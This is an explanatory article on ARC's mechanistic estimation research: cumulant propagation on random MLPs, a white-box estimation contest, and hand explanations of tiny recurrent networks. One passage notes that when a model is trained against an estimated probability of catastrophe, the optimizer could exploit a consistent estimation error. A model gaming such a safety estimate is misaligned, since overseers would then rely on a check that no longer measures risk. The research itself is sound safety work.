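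One possibility is that several gates share inputs. Consider the small circuit (x₁ AND x₂) AND (x₂ AND x₃). Each bracket is TRUE a quarter of the time, so assuming they are independent gives an estimate of 1/16 for the whole circuit. The correct figure is 1/8, because both brackets depend on x₂. Shared inputs could lower the large circuit's average from 0.5 to 0.49. If π lists them, G can correct its estimate without running the circuit.

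The other possibility is that only the first ten bits affect the output. That leaves 1,024 distinct cases, and the circuit happens to output 1 in 49% of them, or about 502. This needs no further explanation, because the number of heads in 1,024 coin tosses typically differs from 512 by about 16. The explanation is only that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. G then runs the circuit once for each of the 1,024 cases and gets the exact average. A sampler with the same number of runs would typically be off by 0.016, which is more than the 0.01 difference between 49% and 50%.

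If G can't afford 1,024 runs, it checks as many cases as it can and counts each of the others as one half. For circuits of this kind, with a coin toss deciding each of the 1,024 outputs, the typical errors are:

| Runs | Sampling | Using the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5 points | 1.6 points |
| 128 | 4.4 points | 1.5 points |
| 512 | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 1,024 | 1.6 points | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 0 |

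As in this example, ARC wants the explanation to cover whatever has a reason and the estimator to use its computing budget on the rest. If an estimator still does worse than sampling, ARC concludes that the explanation was incomplete. It cites a similar argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, who held that if we know why a non-random algorithm does worse than a random one, we should be able to use that knowledge to design a better non-random algorithm.

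However, ARC chose both structures in the example, and both are easy to describe. The argument is persuasive only if every discrepancy that sampling can detect has an explanation of this kind, short enough to fit in π and in a form that G can use. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano supports this assumption with the history of science. Computational experiments often surprise people, as when simulated billiard balls gather on one side of the table, but in essentially every case somebody has eventually found out why. He says the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this the "no coincidence principle". Christiano thinks the principle very likely applies to neural networks too, which he sees as more complex than other computations but not different in kind.

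### Why only match sampling

In the row for 512 runs, the estimator has checked half of the cases, and the other half are unpredictable. Its typical error is half that of sampling, so its mean squared error is a quarter as large. No explanation could make this advantage much bigger, because there is nothing more to explain. ARC expects that for many networks there will be a range of budgets where even the best mechanistic estimate is only slightly better than sampling. Because its principle applies to every network and every budget, ARC claims only that mechanistic estimates can match sampling.

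More structure in a network leaves the estimator fewer unpredictable cases to check, but doesn't make sampling any easier. If only the first four bits mattered, the estimator would get the exact answer from 16 runs, while 16 random samples would still typically miss by about 12.5 percentage points. A trained network should contain a lot of structure, because a network with random weights would almost never perform the task. ARC therefore expects an estimator that matches sampling in the worst case to do substantially better on trained networks, at least when the tolerance ε isn't so small that it requires a very large budget.

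Christiano describes a bolder conjecture, which ARC also believes, that for all problems, additional computation improves the accuracy of mechanistic estimates faster than that of the best empirical method.

### Low error without understanding

Mean squared error is easy to measure, but a method can do well on it without anyone learning much about the network. In 2026 ARC launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a contest to estimate the average outputs of random MLPs with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons each. Entrants try to get the lowest mean squared error within a computing limit. AIcrowd, which hosts the contest, says the best possible algorithms should be mechanistic, but the rules also allow sampling and mixtures of the two.

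In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, the contestant skye_nygaard (2026) describes an entry that uses the same fixed set of input points for every network. The points form a spherical 5-design, which means that the average of any polynomial of degree five or less over the points exactly equals its average over the whole sphere. On 50 test networks, the entry scored 4.2 times better than the contest's sampling reference, after an adjustment for using only 64% of the computing limit.

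It's hard to say whether this method is mechanistic. It doesn't involve random sampling, so it passes ARC's rule of thumb for deductive algorithms. But it infers the average over all inputs from the outputs on a few of them, which ARC's stricter rule forbids. One could defend this inference as a deduction from the premise that these networks are close to low-degree polynomials. But those inputs were chosen before anyone looked at the weights, so they can't reflect anything specific to a particular network.

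The summary of Hilton's talk *Low Probability Estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. It can't yet, because it requires the estimator to be mechanistic, and ARC hasn't defined "mechanistic". The contest entry shows that the lack of a definition is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one.

ARC nevertheless focuses increasingly on mean squared error, which *AlgZoo* describes as easier to work with and more relevant to uses such as low probability estimation. ARC generally considers full understanding, as measured by surprise accounting, the harder goal. But it calls sampling "a challenging baseline" and would regard matching it on most of the larger AlgZoo networks as a major breakthrough.

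### Explanations that nobody can find or check

According to the matching sampling principle, a good explanation exists for every network, but the principle doesn't include a way to find one. An explanation that would take longer than the age of the universe to find is no use to a developer. ARC has a second version of the principle, in which an algorithm must build the explanation during training, in about the same time as the training itself.

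Christiano is much less confident that we can find explanations than that they exist. He puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon at less than 50%. Mathematicians have explained the phenomena they found by hand, but gradient descent finds much more complex ones.

The estimator can also use its explanation without checking that it is true, whereas a false claim in a compact proof would fail the check. ARC allows this because some true facts about a network have no short justification. Suppose that each setting of θ gives a completely different random function, and someone searches all 2ᵇ settings for the one whose average is furthest from one half. Its average will be roughly √b times as far from one half as is typical, so an estimator that outputs one half will have a squared error roughly b times as large as usual. The network has no structure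 that accounts for this, so the explanation can only state that the network is an extreme case, and the estimator has to accept that without checking.

ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can verify. In this example, the estimator would then need about |θ| times as much computing time to match sampling, enough to run the function on every input instead of relying on the assertion. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC doesn't expect this increase of more than a trillion times to be feasible. It prefers to rely on the process that produces the explanation, because an algorithm that monitored the search would detect that the search had selected an extreme case.

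These problems don't arise if the weights are random. We can then put all the weights into the context c and leave θ empty, so π has to be empty too. The estimator receives a random network with no explanation and has to match sampling on average over all such networks. ARC has made most of its progress on problems of this kind.

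## Estimating random networks without sampling

In May 2026, Wilson Wu and colleagues published cumulant propagation, an algorithm that calculates a random network's average output from its weights without running the network. On wide, shallow networks, it is much more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, but it gets worse as networks become narrower or deeper.

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares this result to the base case of a proof by induction. Every network has random weights before training. If a method works at that point and someone finds a way to update the estimator after each training step, the method will also work for the trained network.

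The networks are MLPs in which the input, the output and every hidden layer have the same width n. Each weight is an independent draw from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs for one particular network. Much of the existing theory of random networks averages over the weights instead, which would make this problem trivial because the last layer's weights are as often negative as positive, so the average over all networks is zero. Wu and his coauthors average over networks only when they measure how large the errors were.

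### Describing activations by their cumulants

In a wide network, the input to each ReLU is a weighted sum of many activations from the previous layer. By the central limit theorem, this sum is close to Gaussian even if the activations aren't. The means and covariances describe a Gaussian completely, so they are a good first summary of a layer.

Higher cumulants describe how the distribution departs from a Gaussian. For a single variable, the third cumulant measures how lopsided its distribution is. For three different variables, it measures a dependence among them that can't be found by looking at them in pairs. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each set to +1 or −1 by separate fair coin tosses, and x₃ is their product. Any two of the three are independent, but the product of all three is always 1, so their third cumulant is also 1.

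A cumulant of order k involves k neurons, so a layer of n neurons has about nᵏ of them. At width 256, that is 65,536 covariances, 17 million third cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth cumulants. Higher-order cumulants tend to be smaller, and they shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm tracks cumulants up to some order K and drops the rest.

### One ReLU by hand

If z is a standard Gaussian, the mean of ReLU(z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The mean of z² is 1, and the positive values of z contribute half of this, so the mean of ReLU(z)² is 0.5. The variance of ReLU(z) is therefore 0.5 − 0.399², or about 0.341.

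To find the covariance of two ReLUs' outputs, the algorithm uses a Hermite expansion, which writes a function as a sum of polynomials that are uncorrelated with one another under a Gaussian. For the ReLU it begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) + ...

If the inputs to two ReLUs are standard Gaussians with covariance r, the covariance of the outputs is

0.25r + 0.080r² + ...

The 0.25 is the square of the coefficient of z. In wide random networks, the covariance between two different neurons is typically on the order of 1/√n, which is 1/16 at width 256. For r = 1/16, the first term is 0.0156 and the exact answer is 0.0159, so the algorithm adds little error by dropping the other terms.

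This shortcut fails when the same neuron appears twice. A neuron's variance is its covariance with itself, so r = 1 however wide the network is. The first term alone would give a variance of 0.25 instead of 0.341, which is 27% too low. The algorithm therefore calculates the variances separately. Higher cumulants have the same problem whenever a neuron appears more than once, and the solution is to expand the powers of the activation function as well as the function itself.

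If K is odd, the algorithm also tracks one extra number that summarizes the cumulants of order K + 1 in which every neuron appears in pairs. For K = 1, this number is the layer's total variance. When Wu and colleagues tested a version without these two corrections, its error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider, and it was no longer competitive with sampling.

### Layer by layer

For K = 2, the whole algorithm is short:

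1. Start with the input, where every mean is 0, every variance is 1 and every covariance between different inputs is 0.
2. Apply the layer's weight matrix W. This turns the means μ into Wμ and the covariance matrix Σ into WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat the input to each ReLU as a Gaussian, and calculate the mean and variance of the output.
4. For each pair of different neurons, multiply the covariance by each neuron's probability of being positive. In the example above, both probabilities are 0.5, which gives 0.25r.
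5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every hidden layer, apply the last weight matrix to the means, and return the result.

With one hidden layer, the estimate is exact because the inputs to the ReLUs are Gaussian. It becomes approximate at the second hidden layer, whose inputs are sums of ReLU outputs and therefore slightly skewed. Setting K = 3 or higher lets the algorithm account for this skew.

The steps are the same for higher K but take more computation. To update a cumulant of order k, the algorithm applies W once for each of the k neurons involved, which takes time proportional to nᵏ⁺¹. At the ReLUs, it uses a formula with one term for each way of linking the polynomials in the neurons' expansions through the cumulants of their inputs. It drops the terms that are too small to matter at the chosen K.

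Researchers have calculated means and variances in this way since at least 1999, and Christiano, Neyman and Xu described cumulant propagation for a simpler kind of circuit in 2022. The new parts are the corrections for repeated neurons, the extension to any order and the analysis of the error. ARC says it didn't discover the details that make the method accurate until it had made outperforming sampling its research goal.

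### Two theorems

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error of about 1/nᴷ and takes time proportional to nᴷ⁺¹. Sampling needs about nᴷ runs to reach the same error. Each run takes time proportional to n², for a total of nᴷ⁺², so cumulant propagation is faster by a factor of n.

However, K has to be a whole number. If we want an error slightly below 1/nᴷ, we have to use K + 1, which takes n times as long and uses up the whole advantage. Wu and colleagues therefore prove a weaker guarantee for the basic algorithm, which covers every tolerance ε:

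- **Any ε:** the mean squared error is O(ε²) and the running time is O(n²/ε²), the same as for sampling.
- **ε² = O(1/n²):** the mean squared error is again O(ε²), but the running time is only O(n/ε²).

The second guarantee requires a "factorized" version of the algorithm, which stores the cumulants of order K using about nᴷ⁻¹ numbers instead of nᴷ. This version gives the same answers and is faster by a factor of n when K is 3 or more.

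Both theorems hold on average over random networks, in the limit as n grows while the number of layers stays fixed. The tolerance ε may shrink as the network widens, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. The activation function must also be a polynomial, which the ReLU isn't, so neither theorem applies to the networks in the main experiments. The researchers believe they could, with more work, extend the proofs to nearly any activation function. A more important restriction is that neither theorem establishes how wide a network must be before the advantage appears.

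### Results at realistic widths

Wu and his coauthors tested ReLU networks with widths from 4 to 256, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and K from 1 to 4. They calculated the true averages by running each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) random inputs.

The factorized versions did best, beating sampling at width 256 by a factor of about 1,000 on networks with two hidden layers and about 10 to 100 on networks with four. For some error levels on the four-layer networks, the best version needed less than a hundredth of the operations sampling needed. With eight hidden layers, the method did worse than sampling once K reached 4.

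Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random draws, didn't close the gap on the shallow networks. It improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 1 to 10. The results were similar when the researchers replaced the ReLU with GELU or tanh, two other common activation functions.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. When measured by time on a GPU, cumulant propagation still beat sampling on networks with two hidden layers but often lost on deeper ones. The program spends most of its time on a small share of the operations, which the researchers wrote in ordinary Python and did not optimize. It also computes some values more than once, since the covariance of neurons A and B is the same as that of B and A, and a third cumulant appears up to six times in the full table.

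The operation counts leave out this repetition, as if efficient software for symmetric tables already existed. For the most expensive step of the basic algorithm, they include only 7/18 of the operations at K = 3 and 5/32 at K = 4. Wu and his coauthors expect better software to bring the running time much closer to the operation count. The advantage on shallow networks is large enough to remain if the work increases by a factor of 3 or 6, but nobody has yet shown this advantage in practice for four layers.

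### Rare events

Cumulant propagation has a larger advantage for rare events, which matter most to the argument for safety. To create rare events, the researchers replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 if its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of a 1. They used networks of width 256 with three layers of ReLUs before the threshold, and set K = 3.

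With about as many operations as cumulant propagation uses, a sampler could run the network 5,695 times, so sampling is worse than guessing zero for events less likely than about one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, about two in a million. It remained better than every other method down to about two in 100 million, and below that no method did much better than guessing zero.

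The alternatives included estimating the mean and variance of the threshold's input from samples and assuming that the input is Gaussian, much like the Gaussian Logit Difference method that Wu and Hilton had tried on language models. Estimating the third cumulant from the samples as well gave better results, and calculating it from the weights gave better results still. The shape of the distribution therefore matters for these events, and estimates of it from samples are too noisy.

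This is a much better result for ARC than the one on language models, where methods that searched for suitable inputs performed best. But the event here is a single neuron crossing a fixed threshold in a network with no learned structure. A trained network might produce a catastrophic output through a specific mechanism that the low-order cumulants barely reflect.

### Training without examples

The estimates change smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent can minimize them. Wu and his coauthors tried this with distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The loss is the average squared difference between the student's output A and the teacher's output B, which equals

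(E[A] − E[B])² + Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B).

All of these are means, variances and covariances, so cumulant propagation with K = 2 can estimate them. The researchers treated the two networks as one larger network that receives the same input twice.

They used a random teacher of width 16 and a student of width 8, each with four hidden layers. They also trained another student by ordinary stochastic gradient descent on batches of 36 random inputs, which takes about the same computation per step. After 256 steps, both students had partly learned to imitate the teacher, but stochastic gradient descent was slightly more efficient.

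One possible reason is that the method is reliable only for random weights, and the student's weights stop being random as soon as it learns something. Another is that sampling errors are random and partly cancel from one step to the next, while a mechanistic estimate can be wrong in the same direction at every step. Such a consistent error would be a more serious problem in ARC's plan for training against an estimated probability of catastrophe, because the optimizer could exploit it.

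### Narrow and deep networks

Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error, divided by the variance of the output, is at most

c_K × (L/n)ᴷ

for a network with L hidden layers and width n, where c_K depends only on K. They base this on a rough analysis. In their experiments at width 256 with up to 12 hidden layers, the error grew roughly in proportion to Lᴷ, as the conjecture would suggest.

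With K = 3, doubling the number of layers would then multiply the error by 8. Sampling doesn't have this problem, since extra layers only make each run take longer. The factorized version's running time also grows with L² instead of L, so on a deep enough network it takes more operations than the basic version.

Making the network wider reduces the error only if the depth doesn't grow in proportion, since otherwise L/n stays constant. ARC lists the case where depth and width grow in proportion as an open problem, along with reaching ever smaller errors on a network of fixed width. It believes that somebody can find a sample-free algorithm whose error doesn't grow with depth.

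The approximations are less accurate in narrow networks. At width 4, the typical covariance between neurons is on the order of 1/√4, or 0.5. The first term of the formula for two ReLUs then gives 0.125, while the exact covariance of their outputs is 0.145. The error is 14%, compared with 2% at width 256. The higher cumulants that the approximations drop are also no longer small.

On narrow networks with many layers, raising K often made the estimates worse. Some estimates had a mean squared error more than ten times the variance of the output, whereas a single random run would have had an error equal to the variance. This is discouraging for the small trained networks that ARC also wants to explain, most of which are far narrower than 256.

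### Half-spaces, formulas and permanents

ARC has also matched sampling on some random problems that aren't neural networks. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers problems in which the quantity to average is a product of k factors,

M(c, x) = F(c₁, x) × F(c₂, x) × ... × F(c_k, x).

The estimator knows the random numbers c₁ to c_k and has to average over x. The choice of F determines the problem:

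- **Half-spaces:** k random planes pass through the origin, and each factor is 1 if x lies on a given side of one plane. The average is the probability that x is on the right side of all of them. It is also the probability that k ReLUs in a one-layer random network are all active.
- **Logical formulas:** x assigns TRUE or FALSE to n variables, and each factor is 1 if x satisfies a random clause such as "x₁ or not x₅ or x₈". The average is the share of assignments that satisfy every clause. Computer scientists call counting them #3-SAT.
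- **Permanents:** the factors come from an n × n table of random 0s and 1s, and x is a way of picking one entry from each row so that no two are in the same column. The average is the share of such picks that contain only 1s.

We can make a rough first estimate for 60 clauses by treating them as independent. A clause with three different variables is satisfied by 7/8 of assignments, so a random assignment would satisfy all 60 with probability (7/8)⁶⁰, or about 0.0003. With 20 variables, that is about 350 of the roughly one million assignments. But clauses that share variables aren't independent, and enough sampling would reveal the error. An exact calculation would have to account for how every clause interacts with every other, which quickly becomes infeasible.

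ARC's method alternates between multiplying in one factor exactly and simplifying the result, so ARC calls it a deduction–projection estimator. Cumulant propagation has roughly the same form, since it computes the next layer's cumulants and then drops those that contribute too little to justify the computation they require.

The hard part is choosing what to discard. Let g(x) be the product of the factors so far and f(x) the product of those still to come. The final answer is the average of f(x)g(x), so the estimator needs to keep only the features of g that affect this average. It can do this before processing the remaining factors because their distribution is known. For half-spaces, for example, the region's general direction will matter more than the exact shape of its edges.

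ARC treats functions as vectors and averages ffᵀ over all possible continuations f. The eigenvectors of the resulting matrix are independent features, and each eigenvalue measures how strongly a typical f depends on the corresponding feature. The estimator keeps the features with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue it discards determines the worst possible mean squared error.

This works only if the researchers can find the eigenvectors and calculate with them quickly. So far, they have managed this only for problems with a lot of symmetry. For half-spaces and logical formulas, ARC reports that its estimators roughly match or beat sampling, up to logarithmic factors. ARC has made less progress on permanents. Permanents of tables filled with +1s and −1s are trivial to estimate because the products for different picks are uncorrelated, so an estimator can check as many picks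 as its compute budget allows and count the rest as zero.

ARC has shared these methods as internal notes and hopes to write a paper on them. They are evidence that mechanistic estimation isn't limited to nearly Gaussian sums. Their dependence on symmetry is a concern, though, because training doesn't usually produce weights with such symmetry.

### A contest on deeper networks

ARC was "very confident" that others could improve on cumulant propagation, and it launched the White-Box Estimation Challenge to encourage them. Contestants' programs estimate the average activation of every neuron, but only the estimates for the last layer count towards the ranking. AIcrowd scores each program by multiplying its mean squared error by the share of the computing budget it used, or by one half if it used less than half, so lower scores are better.

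The contest began with a warm-up round in May 2026, and the networks have changed twice since. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) announced much deeper networks and $50,000 in prizes. Phase 2 has $100,000 in prizes and networks that are wider and shallower:

| Round | Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 1/32 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ |
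| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | 2.2 × 10¹² |

In every round, the budget is enough to run the network about 65,000 times, counting one multiplication and one addition per weight.

Mechanistic algorithms haven't yet done as well as the organizers expected. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods in Phase 1 tended to be variations on sampling, and the organizers changed the shape of the networks to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive. If the conjecture about L/n is right, the change reduces the error of cumulant propagation with K = 3 by a factor of up to 512.

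This makes sense for a contest meant to improve a particular kind of method, but it also makes Phase 2 a weaker test of that method. The new networks have the same ratio of layers to width as the four-layer networks of width 256 on which ARC had already beaten sampling. If a mechanistic method won, it would show that the advantage over sampling extends to 16 layers when the network is wide enough, but the problem of deep, narrow networks would remain.

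AIcrowd opened Phase 2, which accepts submissions until October 17, 2026, while it was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries on private networks. Most of the detail about Phase 1 therefore comes from the contestants. One of them, jamesrahenry, surveyed their write-ups with the help of a language model in *A technique census of Phase 1* (August 2026). The survey is unofficial and leaves out everyone who published nothing, including most of the highest-ranked entrants.

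It reports that contestants hit the limits of cumulant propagation in at least five independent ways. In one contestant's tests, the gain from K = 3 fell from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers. The error grew by a factor of 3.1 when the depth doubled from 4 to 8 layers, 7.9 from 8 to 16, and 11.8 from 16 to 32. The last factor exceeds the 8 that growth proportional to L³ would give. K = 4 needed so much memory that it crashed a machine with 122 gigabytes.

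Another entrant, Team Puffi, got results closer to ARC's conjecture. In an update to the survey *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, jamesrahenry (2026) reports that the team found the error growing with depth to the power 2.69 for K = 3 and 4.13 for K = 4. The team also built a mechanistic estimator that keeps compressed fourth cumulants. At 32 layers, its error was 77% lower than that of K = 3 and 48% lower than that of K = 4, but still about eight times that of a method like skye_nygaard's, which runs the network on a fixed set of well-spaced inputs.

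Team Puffi's better-scoring entry used such a set of inputs and added a mechanistic correction. It calculated what the average activations at layer 9 should be, compared them with the averages over its inputs, and used the difference to adjust the final estimate. The correction reduced the final error by about 18%. The entry scored 9.1 × 10⁻⁸, about seven times better than the contest's sampling reference.

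Another contestant, trim_qewas, tested how much methods based on means and covariances could improve. An estimator given the true means and covariances at every layer would score 5.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is better than Team Puffi's score, so these statistics are good enough to compete with these samplers. The difficulty is that small errors in the calculated means and covariances accumulate over 32 layers.

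Some Phase 2 entries still combine the two approaches. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes an entry that weights a form of covariance propagation at 0.75 and sampling at 0.25. Its author reports an error about 25% below the baseline on 100 public networks, using less than a tenth of the computing budget. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reserves a separate prize in each phase for the method that most improves understanding of the problem. ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling, so this prize may well go to an entry that performs worse than sampling.

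## Two very small recurrent networks explained

The networks in the contest have random weights, so estimating their outputs doesn't test whether anyone can explain what training produces. To test this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) released AlgZoo, a public collection of small recurrent networks and transformers trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights and form four families, one per task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the second-largest number in a sequence. It has explained two networks in that family, one with 10 weights and, a little less certainly, one with 32.

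### The second-largest number

The input is a sequence of n numbers, and the right answer is the position of the second-largest. For the sequence 0.3, −1.2, 2.1, 0.9, the answer is the fourth position, which holds 0.9. An ordinary program could read the sequence once, storing the two largest numbers so far and their positions. The network also reads one number at a time, but it can carry only a list of d non-negative activations from one step to the next.

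ARC calls the network with d hidden neurons and n inputs M(d,n). It computes

h₀ = 0

hₜ = ReLU(Whₜ₋₁ + uxₜ), for t = 1, 2, ..., n

logits = Vhₙ.

Here xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the list of activations after that step. The weights are u (d numbers), W (a d × d table) and V (an n × d table). The network outputs one logit for each position, and its answer is the position with the highest logit. It has d + d² + nd weights, which is 10 for M(2,2), 32 for M(4,3) and 432 for M(16,10), the network that ARC has not managed to explain.

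The quantity to estimate is the network's accuracy when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians. Training minimized cross-entropy, which also depends on how confident the network is, but ARC considers the two measures close enough to ignore the difference.

The equations contain no constant terms, so doubling every input doubles every logit and leaves the answer unchanged. With two inputs, the answer therefore depends only on the direction of the point (x₁, x₂) from the origin. If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, every direction is equally likely.

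### Ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so M(2,2) only has to compare its inputs. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong.

ARC's explanation starts by rescaling the two hidden neurons, which I'll call A and B. Since this doesn't change the network's output, we can choose the scale so that A's input weight is +1 and B's is −1. At each step, the neurons then become

A = ReLU(xₜ − p × old A + q × old B)

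B = ReLU(−xₜ + r × old A − s × old B).

In the trained network, p and s are positive and at most 1, while q and r are at least 1. A raises the logit of the first position and lowers that of the second, and B does the reverse. The second logit minus the first is therefore

Δ = βB − αA,

where α and β are positive numbers that come from V. The network picks the second position when Δ is positive, so Δ should be positive whenever x₁ is larger than x₂.

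Suppose x₁ is positive. After the first step, A holds x₁ and B holds 0. The second step gives A = ReLU(x₂ − px₁) and B = ReLU(rx₁ − x₂), which leaves three cases:

| Second input | Active neurons | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below px₁ | B | β(rx₁ − x₂) |
| Between px₁ and rx₁ | Both | (αp + βr)x₁ − (α + β)x₂ |
| Above rx₁ | A | −α(x₂ − px₁) |

In the first case, x₂ is smaller than x₁ because p is at most 1, and Δ is positive, so the network is right. In the last case, x₂ is larger than x₁ and Δ is negative, so the network is also right. It can be wrong only in the middle case, where x₂ is close to x₁ and both neurons are active. There, Δ changes sign exactly at x₁ = x₂ if the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are equal, meaning αp + βr = α + β.

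If x₁ is negative, B holds −x₁ after the first step, and the same reasoning gives three more regions, with q in place of p and s in place of r. The condition for the middle region becomes αq + βs = α + β. The plane therefore has six wedge-shaped regions that meet at the origin. The network's accuracy depends on how closely it satisfies two equations.

ARC found that in both middle regions the coefficients agree to within about 1 part in 2¹¹, or 0.05%. If the coefficient of x₁ is the larger one by that much, for example, the network will wrongly treat 1.0002 as smaller than 1. The line where Δ changes sign has a slope that is wrong by about 2⁻¹¹, and near a slope of 1 this turns the line by half as much, or 2⁻¹² radians. The two thin wedges of wrong answers together cover 2⁻¹¹ radians of a full circle of 2π, so the error rate is about

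1/(2π × 2¹¹), or 1 in 13,000.

This is very close to the error rate that ARC measured by running the network.

The equations don't require p, q, r and s to be individually close to 1. If α = β, p = 0.8 and r = 1.2, the errors cancel and the network is exactly right for every positive x₁. On the input (3, 2.9), A would be 0.5 and B would be 0.7, and the network would correctly choose the second position.

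The simplest exact solution sets all four numbers to 1. ARC wrote down such a network by hand, with 1 or −1 for every weight. On the input (3, 1), it works as follows:

1. The first input is 3. A becomes ReLU(3) = 3 and B becomes ReLU(−3) = 0, so the hidden state is (3, 0).
2. The second input is 1. A becomes ReLU(1 − 3) = 0 and B becomes ReLU(−1 + 3) = 2, so the hidden state is (0, 2).
3. The first logit is A − B = −2 and the second is B − A = 2. The network chooses the second position, which is correct because 1 is smaller than 3.

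For any pair of inputs, A ends up with x₂ − x₁ when x₂ is larger, and B ends up with x₁ − x₂ when x₁ is larger, so this network is 100% accurate.

ARC's estimate for the trained network took only a handful of operations, and ARC says that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to get as close. This comparison slightly overstates the method's advantage, because guessing 100% without looking at the weights would also have been within 1 in 13,000. The calculation is more impressive on a damaged network. If the two coefficients differed by 20% in both middle regions, the same geometry would give the error rate, about 2.9%, to as many digits as we like. An estimate from a thousand random inputs would typically be off by half a percentage point.

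### Forty bits

To decide whether it fully understood M(2,2), ARC added up the bits of surprise in the explanation. Rescaling the neurons adds nothing, because it works for any weights. Deriving the form of the six regions adds nothing either, since it follows from facts already checked. The surprise comes from the checks themselves:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The signs of the ten weights | 10 |
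| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 |
| That the coefficients agree to 1 part in 2¹¹ in both middle regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The last check adds 11 bits of surprise per region because two unrelated numbers would agree that closely only about once in 2¹¹ cases. The calculation is nearly exact, so it leaves almost no surprise about the network's accuracy.

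The four bits for the outer regions look unnecessary. In the table of cases above, the ratio of the two coefficients is r in the first row and p in the last, and ARC had already compared both with 1. The same is true of q and s when x₁ is negative. Leaving out these checks would reduce the total to 36 bits, which doesn't affect the conclusion because ARC claims only "around 40".

More than half of the surprise comes from the two near-equalities, which the explanation attributes only to training. ARC is still fairly comfortable calling M(2,2) fully understood, because training probably had to adjust the coefficients until they were almost equal.

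### How regions multiply

ARC describes this analysis as fairly "brute force" because it amounts to checking the regions one by one, after some work to reduce the number of checks. This is practical for six regions. But each additional input adds a step to the calculation, which has the same effect as adding a layer, and each step can split the existing regions into smaller ones.

We can work out an upper limit on the number of regions with a formula from *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021). Each ReLU switches on or off along a flat boundary: a point on a line, a line in a plane, and so on. In k dimensions, m such boundaries create at most

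C(m,0) + C(m,1) + ... + C(m,k)

regions, where C(m,j) is the number of ways to choose j things from m. Four lines, for example, divide a plane into at most 1 + 4 + 6 = 11 pieces.

For M(4,3), the sign of x₁ gives two cases, and in each case only the ratios x₂/x₁ and x₃/x₁ matter. The four ReLUs in the second step can switch at up to four values of x₂/x₁, which makes at most five intervals. In the third step, they can switch along up to four lines, which cut each interval's strip of the plane into at most 11 pieces. There are therefore at most 2 × 5 × 11 = 110 regions. The same method gives six for M(2,2), which is correct, and about 4 × 10³¹ for M(16,10).

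*On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a general recurrence for the number of regions. Each new layer divides every existing region into one or more pieces, and the total number of pieces is the new number of regions. If every layer divides each region into at least C pieces, L layers produce at least Cᴸ regions. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) proves that, for a fixed number of inputs, the largest possible number of regions grows exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

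*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023) gives an example of this kind of growth with a single input between 0 and 1. One layer of four ReLUs turns the input into a zigzag with four straight pieces, each of which covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A second such layer turns each piece into a complete zigzag, for a total of 16 pieces, and L layers produce 4ᴸ pieces.

Ten such layers need fewer than 200 parameters, or less than 6,400 bits at 32 bits each. But the output has over a million pieces. Even at one bit per piece, an explanation that checked them all would need more than 160 times as many bits as the parameters, so it would fail ARC's test for full understanding. A much shorter explanation is that every layer folds the interval in the same way.

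Trained networks may not come close to these limits. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* notes that in networks with random starting weights, the expected number of regions depends mainly on the number of neurons, not the depth. ARC's announcement gives no count for its larger networks. But M(16,10) has only 13,824 bits of weights, so with one check per region the explanation would be too long unless the network had fewer than about 14,000 regions, a tiny fraction of 4 × 10³¹.

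Checking regions also compares poorly with sampling as the number of regions grows, because sampling needs no extra runs. Each region also becomes harder to measure as inputs are added. With two inputs, the share of inputs in a region is its angle divided by 2π. With three, the angle becomes a solid angle, which still has a manageable formula. With ten, there is generally no simple formula, and measuring even one region is a version of the half-spaces problem for which ARC had to develop a separate estimator.

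### Thirty-two weights

M(4,3) has an accuracy of 98.5%. A computer can easily check all 110 of its possible regions, but ARC considers a purely brute-force explanation inadequate even for this network.

A rough calculation suggests why. ARC's explanation of M(2,2) used 26 bits for six regions. At the same rate, 110 regions would take about 480 bits, which is under the upper limit of 1,024 bits set by the weights of M(4,3). However, the whole explanation of M(2,2) used only an eighth as many bits as its weights, and if training selected M(4,3) to a similar degree, 480 bits would be several times too many.

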